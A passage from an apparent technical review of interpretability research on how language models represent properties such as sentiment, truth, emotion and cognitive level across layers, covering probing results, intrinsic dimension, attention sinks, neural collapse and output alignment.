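Tigges and colleagues traced sentiment from token to token in Pythia-2.8B, using short stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should rate "nervous" as more likely than "excited". The attention heads that mattered for this prediction attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words before it. Their output went to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads used it for the prediction.

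To measure how much the commas contributed, the researchers froze the attention weights and replaced the values the heads read at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the comma reduced it by 37%. Punctuation mattered more when more text followed the phrases. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the words before them when no extra text followed, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

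Commas also carry sentiment information in real film reviews. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the drop from ablating it at every token. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with the average hidden state for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points. This suggests that most of what the commas contributed to the model's prediction lay along the sentiment direction.

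Layer sweeps at the comma and at the last token can give different depths for the same property in the same text, because the depth measured at the last token also includes the layers the model uses to move the property there.

### How truth can become linear

Truth is harder to compute than sentiment because no word is true by itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer can compute it. The training sequences have four tokens, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", where each country should be followed by its capital. Either both capitals are correct or both are random, so a model that detects a mistake in the first pair can avoid relying on the capital it memorized when predicting the second.

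Real text gives a weaker version of the same incentive. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. In the toy data, detecting the mistake saves up to $H_2(\rho)$ bits per prediction, where $\rho$ is the share of true sequences and $H_2$ is the binary entropy. This is at most 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

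After training, the attention block's matrix $W$ treats a country $x$ and a capital $y$ in opposite ways:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is its unembedding vector, $g(x)$ is the correct capital of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the country whose capital is $y$. All four coefficients are positive. "France" contributes $-\text{France} + \text{Paris}$, and "Paris" contributes $+\text{France} - \text{Paris}$. If the coefficients are equal, the two contributions cancel. For "France Rome" nothing cancels, and the sum is $-\text{France} + \text{Italy} + \text{Paris} - \text{Rome}$. False statements therefore leave a longer vector than true ones.

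No linear rule can use this difference in length directly. The hidden states for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same vector as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so a linear rule fails here for the same reason it can't find negated sentiment in averaged word vectors.

The normalisation step that follows solves the problem by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose all the coefficients are 1 and the contributions of the position vectors cancel. At the capital, the hidden state consists of the token's own vector, a vector marking its position, and the average of the two contributions. Its squared length is 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the entry that marks the position is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ for true statements and $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ for false ones, so a linear rule can separate them. This also helps the model, because dividing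 by a smaller length makes its next prediction more confident after a true statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained three-layer models. In four of five runs, the first layer made truth separable at the first capital, and the second layer copied the signal to the next country, where the model used it. A probe on the second country would put the onset at layer 2, one layer after truth became separable at the first capital.

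They don't claim that large models use this mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B they found no sign that normalisation creates the separation, and truth became readable gradually over many layers. This is unsurprising, since normalisation in models of this kind acts on a copy that a block reads and leaves the residual stream unchanged. But Llama-3-8B behaved as predicted, making the correct ending of a statement about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. For these statements, which were about the languages people speak, a probe was more than 95% accurate at all middle and late layers, and its accuracy peaked at layer 11 of 32.

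### Measured profiles

Curves that rise and then stay flat, like this one for truth, are common. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) found them for Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The study probed the last token of 1,128 questions, 188 per level, in four models. In every model, the probes passed 90% accuracy in the first third of the layers and stayed high, compared with 17% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the text reached 73% with weighted word counts and 62% with sentence embeddings.

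For emotions, probe accuracy peaked and then dipped slightly in the last layers. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and averaged the hidden states over the prompt. They then trained a probe for every pair of emotions and averaged the accuracies. In Gemma-2-9B the average was above 0.9 at every layer, so the peak was slight. In Mistral-7B the average ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89. The probes used only comments that the model had labelled correctly (about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral), so their accuracy could reflect either the comment's emotion or the answer the model was about to give. For mislabelled comments, the hidden states moved with depth away from the true emotion and towards the one the model would name.

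Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, gave models the same multiple-choice question with two different instructions, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. They added a token that the model had never seen to the end of each prompt and compared its hidden states. The instructions were hard to tell apart in early layers and clearly distinct in the middle. The paper describes the separation as fading in the late layers of both models it tested, but any fading in GLM-4-9B is mild, because the layers with at least 80% of the maximum score run from layer 21 to layer 40, the last one.

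Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) report the outlier. They compared 20 idiomatic phrases, such as "bite the bullet", with 20 ordinary sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 97.5% and stayed there. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at layer 0, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the last layer.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the hidden states of its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They then compared projections onto these directions across layers rather than measuring a probe's accuracy. In one pair of prompts, a marriage has been really "hard" or really "good" lately, and the text that follows, about an anniversary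 party, is identical. In early layers, the projections differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all on the shared words. In later layers, the difference persisted through the shared words to the point where the model was about to reply.

In another prompt, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and feels great. At the digit, early layers showed no systematic difference between the doses, but in later layers the projection onto "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose. Early layers also gave similar projections at the emotion word for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but by the late layers the projection for the negated version had fallen to near zero.

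The table gives layer numbers, with normalised depth in brackets.

| Property and source | Model and number of layers | Onset | Peak | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth of simple facts, Ravfogel and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 32 | by the middle layers | 11 (0.34) | above 95% |
| Cognitive level of a question, Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Qwen3-4B, 36 | 2 (0.06) | plateau | flat |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 4 (0.13) | plateau | flat |
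| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 32 | 4 (0.13) | plateau | flat |
| | Gemma-3-4B, 34 | 11 (0.32) | plateau | flat |
| Emotion of a comment, Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B, 42 | first layer | 20 (0.48) | slight drop |
| | Mistral-7B, 32 | after the early layers | 27 (0.84) | slight drop |
| Choosing or eliminating answers, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 | after the early layers | 11–20 (0.39–0.71) | fades |
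| | GLM-4-9B, 40 | after the early layers | 21–40 (0.53–1.00) | at least 80% of maximum |
| Idiomatic or ordinary phrase, Bollepally and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 | early to middle layers | 12–16 (0.75–1.00) | stays at peak |
| | Gemma-3-1B, 26 | 0 | 0 | near chance |
| Emotion in context, Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, undisclosed | after the early layers | not measured | context persists |

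The figures for cognitive level are the first layers to reach 90% accuracy, while the ranges for choosing or eliminating answers include every layer within 20% of the maximum. Because these criteria differ, comparisons within a study are more reliable than those between studies.

### Does a harder property appear deeper?

Properties that depend on context become separable later than properties of single words. The best evidence is from Leung, who found that plain sentiment was fully readable at layer 0 of Gemma 3 1B, while negated sentiment took until layer 8. The results for Claude fit this pattern, with the emotional tone of a word available early and anything that depends on context available later.

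The depth at which a property becomes separable seems to depend on how much of the text the model has to combine, which can differ from how abstract the property sounds. Bloom's levels sound abstract, yet probes on three of the four models passed 90% by layer 4. Questions at each level tend to use typical verbs, such as "define" for recall and "design" for creation, so attention needs to carry little more than a verb to the last token. The probes' mistakes fit this explanation. They mostly confused neighbouring levels, but they also mixed up "apply" and "create", two distant levels whose questions are often phrased as commands. The probes beat the text-only classifiers by about 17 points, but some of that lead may come from the model's information about which words are similar. Word counts lack this information, and the model can use it without processing the question. A probe on averaged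 token vectors at layer 0 would show how much of the lead it explains.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in preliminary tests with other pairs of instructions. Chinese and English instructions were easy to tell apart in both shallow and deep layers, and in those between. The difference between instructions to answer directly and instructions to reason first was clearest in the middle and late layers. Language shows in almost every word, but the choice between answering directly and reasoning first mainly affects what the model writes next.

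Telltale words are a particular problem in emotion studies. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier claims about emotion circuits all rest on texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might detect the word "devastated" instead of the feeling. If words gave away many of the labels, one would expect high accuracy from the first layer, as in Gemma-2-9B. The Tylenol prompts are a better test because the two versions differ by a single digit, which has no emotional tone.

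### Does the model family matter?

With identical questions and probes, the onset for Bloom's levels ranged across models from 6% of depth in Qwen3-4B to 32% in Gemma-3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model, which share an architecture, had the same onset.

However, model families aren't consistently early or late across properties. Gemma was the latest of the models for Bloom's levels but the earliest for emotions and idioms. Depth also varies with model size within a family. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) trained probes to tell sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering prompts apart. Accuracy in GPT-2 medium rose sharply after the midpoint and levelled off in the last layers, while accuracy in the smaller DistilGPT2 peaked in the middle.

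The most consistent difference between model families in these studies is a drop in separability in Mistral-7B's late layers. The drop appears in work on emotions and in Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, which probed four models for 16 categories of task. In all four models, some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. But the study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and Bouwens warns against interpreting the exact order.

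### Token position and preprocessing

Token position explains some of the early scores in the table, because the emotion and idiom studies both averaged over tokens, so their probes had access to every word from layer 0. It can't explain why Gemma started high in both studies while Mistral and Llama started low.

The scale of the hidden states might affect how accurate a probe is at each layer. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights. If one model's hidden states are a hundred times smaller than another's, its probe needs weights a hundred times larger to give the same scores, and the penalty on them is 10,000 times higher. The penalty then pushes the probe towards the difference-in-means direction, which can be much less accurate. Gemma models multiply their token vectors by the square root of the number of dimensions before the first layer, which is a factor of about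 60 in Gemma-2-9B. Mistral and Llama models don't. If the probes were fitted to unscaled hidden states, part of the rise in accuracy in Mistral and Llama could come from hidden states growing with depth. Nobody seems to have tested this on these data, but standardising each coordinate first, as Raimondi and Gabbrielli did, would be an easy way to do it.

In Bouwens's results, the order in which the 16 categories became readable depended strongly on how the hidden states were scaled. The order from standardised coordinates had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the order from raw hidden states, and 0.10 with the order from hidden states scaled to length one.

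Token position also changes what a direction measures at a fixed layer. About two thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, projections onto the emotion directions at the end of the user's message mostly reflected the user's emotion. At the colon just before the reply, they reflected the reply's emotion. Their correlation with the emotion in the model's response was 0.87 at the colon and 0.59 at the end of the user's message. Layer sweeps for emotion at these two positions would therefore measure different speakers' emotions.

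### The metric can create a late decline

The decline in Gemma-3-1B is the strongest apparent evidence that a property can be lost with depth, but the method weakens it considerably. At each layer, Bollepally and colleagues probed only 15 of the hidden state's 1,152 coordinates, chosen because they contributed most to the variance across the 40 sentences. As the earlier example with the noisy second axis showed, the coordinates that vary most need not contain the property. If a few unrelated coordinates grow large in Gemma's later layers, they would displace useful ones from the 15, and accuracy would fall even if idioms were still perfectly separable. Leung probed the full hidden states of a Gemma 3 1B model and found only a slight late dip for plain sentiment.

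The sample is also only 40 sentences, so an accuracy of 85% (34 correct) has a standard error of about 6 points. A probe might succeed at layer 0 by detecting grammatical form, since "bite the bullet" is a bare phrase while "the dog is outside" is a full sentence.

In the same model, the distance between the class averages grew until layer 25 and collapsed only at the final output, although the probe's accuracy had started declining earlier. In the study of Bloom's levels, the distance between neighbouring levels kept growing long after accuracy had plateaued. Raimondi and Gabbrielli interpret this as deeper layers amplifying the distinction. But they didn't divide the distances by the spread within each level, and hidden states usually get longer with depth, so the distances would grow even if the levels overlapped as much as before.

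The late fading that Gao and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B also depends on their metric. They scored each short block of neighbouring coordinates separately and averaged the best scores. A distinction spread evenly over thousands of coordinates therefore scores much lower than one concentrated in a few neighbouring coordinates, even if a probe on all the coordinates would detect both perfectly.

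*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) provides an extreme case of two metrics giving different results. It put 19 standing instructions, in five categories, in front of 100 queries. A probe on the change in the hidden states identified the category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the queries with and without the instruction, changed only at some layers, and for safety instructions it stayed near its maximum of 1 throughout. The paper concludes that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, but a CKA near 1 doesn't show that an instruction had little effect. CKA subtracts the average hidden state before it compares anything, so it would be exactly 1 if an instruction moved every query's hidden state by the same vector, even though a probe would detect the move perfectly.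 Steering adds just such a constant vector, and it can change behaviour a great deal.

### How the older picture changed

The idea that properties appear in a fixed order goes back to Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), whose *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* found parts of speech in BERT's earlier layers, followed by sentence structure and then by which expressions refer to the same thing. Later papers generalized this. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), for example, cites it among the evidence that language models represent linguistic and emotional features best at mid-depth and that the final layers add little. The original result concerned grammar and meaning in a model that reads in both directions, so it is weak evidence for a rule about emotions in models that generate text. Hewitt and Liang's control-task results for parts of speech in ELMo make even the grammatical part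 harder to interpret.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the starting point for work on truth, found that true and false statements separate linearly in Llama models and traced much of the signal to the punctuation at the end of the statement. Later studies also found linear separation, but found that it depends more on the layer. Poulis and colleagues' results in Llama-3.1-8B show that the layer where truth becomes linearly separable depends on whether the test includes negation.

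In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin and colleagues (2024) probed models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on factual, emotional and reasoning tasks, and concluded that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. Leung's pair of sentiment tasks supports a version of this. But complexity and wording usually vary together across datasets. A dataset whose labels follow from a few words will look simple, whatever concept it is supposed to represent, and Bloom's levels show how early an apparently complex property can appear when this happens. Concept depth is better thought of as depending on the dataset, token position and probe as well as the concept.

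### Separability and steerability during training

Linear separability develops during training, which a depth profile of a finished model doesn't show. In a fully trainable version of the toy model, with 99% true sequences, the network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly separable only after about 7,500, and quite suddenly. Separation took longer when more of the training sequences were true, as one would expect, because the model gains little from detecting rare falsehoods.

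Pythia-6.9B went through the same sequence more slowly. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it groups of four statements and trained a probe to tell whether the context was true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Unlike in the toy model, separability began to rise while the model was still learning the facts. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. Scores on an untrained network were no better than chance, so training must account for the separation. This is less clear for harmfulness in Olmo 3 7B, which a probe could read from an untrained network.

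In *How Does Controllability Emerge in Language Models During Pretraining?*, She et al. (2025) found that steering becomes effective at intermediate stages of training, and at different stages even for related emotions such as anger and sadness. Concepts also became more linearly separable as training progressed, and this correlated strongly with how well steering worked. The correlation is limited evidence of a causal link, because many abilities improve together over training. For example, a model that has only just learned to write coherent angry sentences will respond poorly to steering with an anger direction, however well that direction separates angry texts from calm ones.

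## How the dimension of the whole representation changes with depth

Researchers use "compression" for two changes, either of which can happen without the other. In one, a single property comes to fit in one direction. In the other, the whole set of hidden states at a layer comes to occupy fewer dimensions, whatever the texts are about.

Suppose a hidden state has ten coordinates. The first is +1 if a review's adjective is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. The second is −1 if the adjective is negated and +1 otherwise. The other eight vary independently and are unrelated to sentiment. The review's overall sentiment is the product of the first two coordinates. As with the negated adjectives discussed earlier, no linear rule on these coordinates can classify every review correctly.

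A layer that sets the last eight coordinates to zero reduces the cloud from ten dimensions to two, but doesn't help a linear probe read the sentiment. A layer that instead writes the product of the first two coordinates into an eleventh coordinate increases the cloud to eleven dimensions, and a linear probe can then read the sentiment from one direction.

### Measuring the dimension of a cloud

The simplest measure of dimension is the number of principal components needed to account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. This counts straight directions, so it overstates the dimension of anything curved. The circle of weekdays takes up two components, although the angle alone specifies a position on it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position locally, which is one for the circle.

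Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated intrinsic dimension from just two distances per point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. The method assumes that points are scattered at random with the same density throughout a small neighbourhood. Let $V_1$ be the volume of the ball around a point that just reaches its nearest neighbour, and $V_2$ the extra volume needed to reach the second. These two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, so the chance that $V_2/V_1$ exceeds $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the $d$-th power of distance, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ exactly when $V_2/V_1$ exceeds $m^d - 1$. Therefore

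$$P(\mu > m) = \frac{1}{1 + (m^d - 1)} = m^{-d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

where the second formula is the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points. In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions, the median ratio is only $2^{1/20} = 1.035$. If the average of $\ln \mu$ is 0.05, the estimate is 20.

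Noise can inflate this estimate because it fills extra dimensions at very small scales. The estimate also doesn't measure class separation. If two classes are far apart, each point's two nearest neighbours belong to its own class, so moving the classes further apart doesn't change the estimate.

A third measure uses entropy. Put the hidden states in the rows of a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, and let $p_j$ be each one's share of the total squared length:

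$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares, $H = \log_2 k$, so $2^H$ is an effective number of directions. The rows can come from many texts or from the tokens of a single text, and these two choices can give profiles that don't resemble each other.

### Expansion, then contraction

Valeriani and colleagues ran about 25,000 proteins through the ESM-2 models, which are trained to fill in missing amino acids, and averaged each protein's hidden states over its tokens. In the largest model, the intrinsic dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the rest, and rose again near the output. In image models trained to predict the next pixel, the dimension peaked at between 25 and 32, depending on the model's size. In the two larger image models, it then fell to about 22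 at 30–40% of depth and rose to a second, lower peak.

To find where meaning was clearest, they measured the share of each point's nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. For proteins, a class was a group with common ancestry, excluding close relatives. The share was about 0.8 on the low plateau but only 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, the share peaked at about 40% of depth, reaching 0.35 in the largest model. In both cases, semantic content was clearest after the first peak in dimension. Their evidence on language is preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, the dimension profile for film-review sentences had three peaks and two minima, and neighbours most often had the same sentiment at the first minimum, at 30% of depth.

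Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 32 layers each and reached a different conclusion. They used the last token of 20-token passages and a version of the estimator that is less sensitive to noise because it compares more distant neighbours. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, although the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. It had a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stayed low at every layer when the tokens were shuffled, and the peak was absent before training, so the peak depends on what the model has learned about language.

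Semantic content became readable during this peak. Probes for sentence length got worse around its start, while probes for abnormal word order and out-of-place words came close to their best accuracy within it. So did linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, and their accuracy then stayed high until the last layer. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), the layers that best predicted people's brain responses to language also tended to have high intrinsic dimension.

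Cheng and colleagues note that the two studies used different methods. One difference, between testing with a trained probe and testing with nearest neighbours, could explain much of the disagreement. Unrelated variation can keep texts with the same sentiment from being nearest neighbours, but a trained probe can ignore it. A property could therefore become linearly readable at the peak but show up among nearest neighbours only once the unrelated variation has shrunk. Running both tests on the same language model would check this.

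Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity performed about the same after the peak, even though the representation lost dimensions. This is the most informative result on late compression.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error. This is weak evidence because the 15 data points come from only five models, and three of the points are from OPT-6.7B, which has by far the latest peak.

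*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) scored every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The paper also found that the entropy of the tokens within each text dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M but stayed high throughout BERT.

The drop in dimension has been attributed to training on next-token prediction, partly because an image model trained to predict the next patch has a similar dip. But Mamba, a state-space model, is also trained to predict the next token, and its curve is much flatter, so next-token training can't be the whole explanation.

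### How one token can compress a whole text

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the mid-depth drop in entropy to a single token, the special marker that many models put at the start of every text. Within the first few layers, the norm of this token's hidden state typically grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because a few of its coordinates take on enormous values, known as massive activations.

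Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits, or 100 effective directions. If the first token's hidden state grows to length 100, its direction accounts for 10,000/10,099 of the total squared length, or 99%. The entropy falls to 0.14 bits, or 1.1 effective directions, even though the other 99 hidden states haven't changed.

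Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, $R$ the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the most that the squared projections onto any one direction can add up to. Projecting onto the first token's direction gives $M + \alpha R$, so

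$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the resulting limit on entropy was almost exactly the measured value, so the large activation accounts for nearly all of the drop. An intervention on Llama-3-8B supports this. When the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's output at the first token, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

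By this measure, compression starts within the first fifth of the network and lasts until about 85% of depth, which complicates the claim that it belongs to late layers. In the last layers, the other tokens' hidden states grow until their lengths are closer to the first token's, and the entropy rises again. Two other measurements also suggest late expansion. In a study described earlier, explaining 95% of the variance took more components in the middle-to-late layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B into a large dictionary of learned directions and found that the number of directions active on more than a tenth of tokens rose sharply just before the unembedding.

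The mid-depth drop is also weak evidence about any property of the text. A probe on the last token doesn't use the first token's hidden state, so the length of that vector can't directly affect the probe's score. A probe on the average over tokens is more at risk, because the first token's large vector is almost the same for every text and adds a fixed vector divided by the number of tokens. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as a typical hidden state, it contributes 50 typical lengths to the average of a 20-token text and 25 to that of a 40-token text. If the classes differ in number of tokens, a probe could then easily separate them by that difference instead of by the property being studied.

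Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression is why middle layers do well on tasks like classification. In their tests, too, performance on such tasks peaked at 25–75% of depth. But entropy can collapse without making the other tokens easier to classify, as in the example with 100 tokens. The effect is more plausibly indirect. In these layers, many attention heads attend mostly to the first token, which makes them nearly inactive and limits further mixing between tokens. Removing the large activation and rerunning the probes would be a more direct test.

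*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse at layer 11 of the DNA model Evo and recommends using layer 10, just before compression fully sets in. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression makes a layer useful, although the choice was based partly on geometry and numerical stability.

### The theoretical case for late compression

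The best theoretical argument for late compression comes from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in classifiers in 2020. When training continues after a network already classifies every training example correctly, the examples of each class shrink towards a single point in the last hidden layer, and the class averages move towards equal distances from each other.

The convexity argument behind LEACE also helps explain the shrinking. If the final classifier's weights are held fixed, replacing every hidden state in a class with the class average can't raise the average training loss. With an added penalty on the length of hidden states, the replacement lowers the total loss unless the hidden states in each class were already identical.

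With $K$ classes, the collapsed points span $K-1$ dimensions. With two classes, the whole cloud shrinks to two points on a line, so both kinds of compression happen at once.

Neural collapse describes only the end of the network. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, looked at the layers before it in image classifiers. They measured how poorly the classes separate at layer $\ell$ with

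$$D_\ell = \operatorname{tr}\left(S_w S_b^{+}\right), \qquad D_\ell \approx \rho^{\ell} D_0$$

where $S_w$ is the average covariance within classes, $S_b$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $S_b^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which stands in for an inverse because $S_b$ has low rank. The second formula is their law of data separation: each layer multiplies $D$ by about the same factor $\rho$. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its initial value.

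For two equally common classes, $D$ equals $4/d'^2$, where $d'$ is measured along the difference in means. At the rate in this example, $d'$ would grow by about 11% per layer and double about every seven layers. Separation would be best in the last layer, and no single layer would stand out as the one where the property forms.

The law has limits even for image classifiers. He and Su measured it on training data. It failed when they left out batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, and in residual networks it held for whole blocks instead of single layers. In a draft of their paper, they note that it doesn't seem to hold for BERT.

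The flat accuracy curves of language models aren't enough to refute this law, since accuracy would level off under it too. A fair test would compare $D$ or $d'$ across layers on held-out texts.

### What carries over to next-token prediction

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, but it violates most of the conditions for neural collapse. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 possible next tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so the class averages can't all be equally far apart. The classes are also very unbalanced, since a few tokens are common and most are rare. In classifiers with strong imbalance, the output vectors of rare classes can merge, which researchers call minority collapse.

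Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle. "York" is one of many plausible continuations after "New" but almost certain after "the Grand Old Duke of". If the model mapped both contexts to the same point, it would have to make the same prediction for both. Training can't drive the loss to zero on such data, but it can lower the loss by keeping contexts apart when they need different predictions, even if the same token follows.

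In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) looked for a counterpart to their earlier law by fitting a linear regression at each layer to predict the next token's index in the vocabulary. The share of variance the regression left unexplained fell by a roughly constant factor per layer in many models, including Llama, Mistral and Mamba. He and Su conclude that every layer contributes equally to prediction.

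That is a strong conclusion to draw from this measure. Index numbers are mostly arbitrary labels, so a prediction that is off by one can correspond to a completely different word. The improvement can also be small. In GPT-1, the factor was about 0.993 per layer, so the unexplained share fell by only about 7% between the first and last of its 12 layers.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of sufficiently large models stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply.

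He and Su also used each layer to predict tokens' index numbers. Deeper layers were worse at predicting the current and previous tokens but better at predicting future ones, which suggests that later layers discard some information about the input. Cheng and colleagues' results are more mixed, because the accuracy of their probes for particular words recovered somewhat after the peak in dimension.

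A weaker version of the convexity argument does carry over. If two contexts have the same next-token probabilities, giving them the same hidden state at the last layer doesn't hurt the model's predictions, because only the unembedding uses that state. Doing so at a middle layer could hurt them, because later layers can still use its hidden states to predict tokens further ahead. The last layer might therefore group contexts by their next-token probabilities. A property such as harmfulness would then have to remain separable there only to the extent that it changes those probabilities.

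## How late layers align a property with the output vocabulary

A property can be perfectly separable at the last layer and still have no effect on what the model writes. As with the logit lens, the choice between "positive" and "negative" depends only on the hidden state's projection onto the difference between those two tokens' unembedding vectors. A property's output alignment is how closely its direction matches such a difference.

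Suppose sentiment has a d′ of 10 along its best direction, and the hidden states have the same spread in every direction. If that direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, d′ along the difference is 1. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the model picks the right token 69% of the time. If later layers turn the sentiment direction until the cosine is 0.5, the model picks the right token 99% of the time. A probe would score almost 100% both before and after the turn.

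Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, state this as a theorem. Let $S(v)$ be the share of texts that fall on the correct side of zero when projected onto $v$. For a task with two possible answers,

$$\text{accuracy} \le S^* = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} S(v)$$

because the model's own rule is just one of the linear rules that $S^*$ ranges over. The two sides are equal if the difference between the answer tokens lies along the best direction and no third token outscores both answers.

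### Separability first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models on six classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Each prompt contained eight solved examples followed by a new text, and ended just before the answer. At every layer, they trained a probe on half of the last-token hidden states and scored it on the other half. They also measured alignment in several ways, including the share of the variance along the difference between the answer tokens. In Llama-2-70B, probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off. The alignment measures rose only after that, all at about the same depth.

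*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) replicated this pattern in Llama-3-8B on three datasets: SST-2 (film-review sentiment), AG-News (four news topics) and TREC (six types of question). Probe accuracy peaked in the early-to-middle layers. The cosine similarity between the hidden states and the correct answer's unembedding vector rose sharply only in the final layers.

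That cosine is a weaker measure than Yang and colleagues' because a hidden state can move towards "positive" and "negative" equally. Choraria and colleagues found signs of such a shared movement when they applied the unembedding at each layer. If the prompt contained examples, the tokens with substantial probability narrowed to the set of answers in later layers. Without examples, many tokens kept substantial probability. So part of the rise in cosine probably comes from the model narrowing down which words count as answers. Measures based on the difference between two answer tokens cancel any shared movement.

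The depth at which the second phase starts varies a lot. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the main directions of variation for film reviews in Llama-2-70B. This gave irrelevant tokens at layer 20, but "negative" ranked second at layer 21, about a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers.

The second phase also depends on the examples. Without them, probe accuracy was nearly as high, but the model's task accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower and alignment rose much less. Alignment also rose less when the researchers kept the examples but replaced their answers with symbols such as @ and #.

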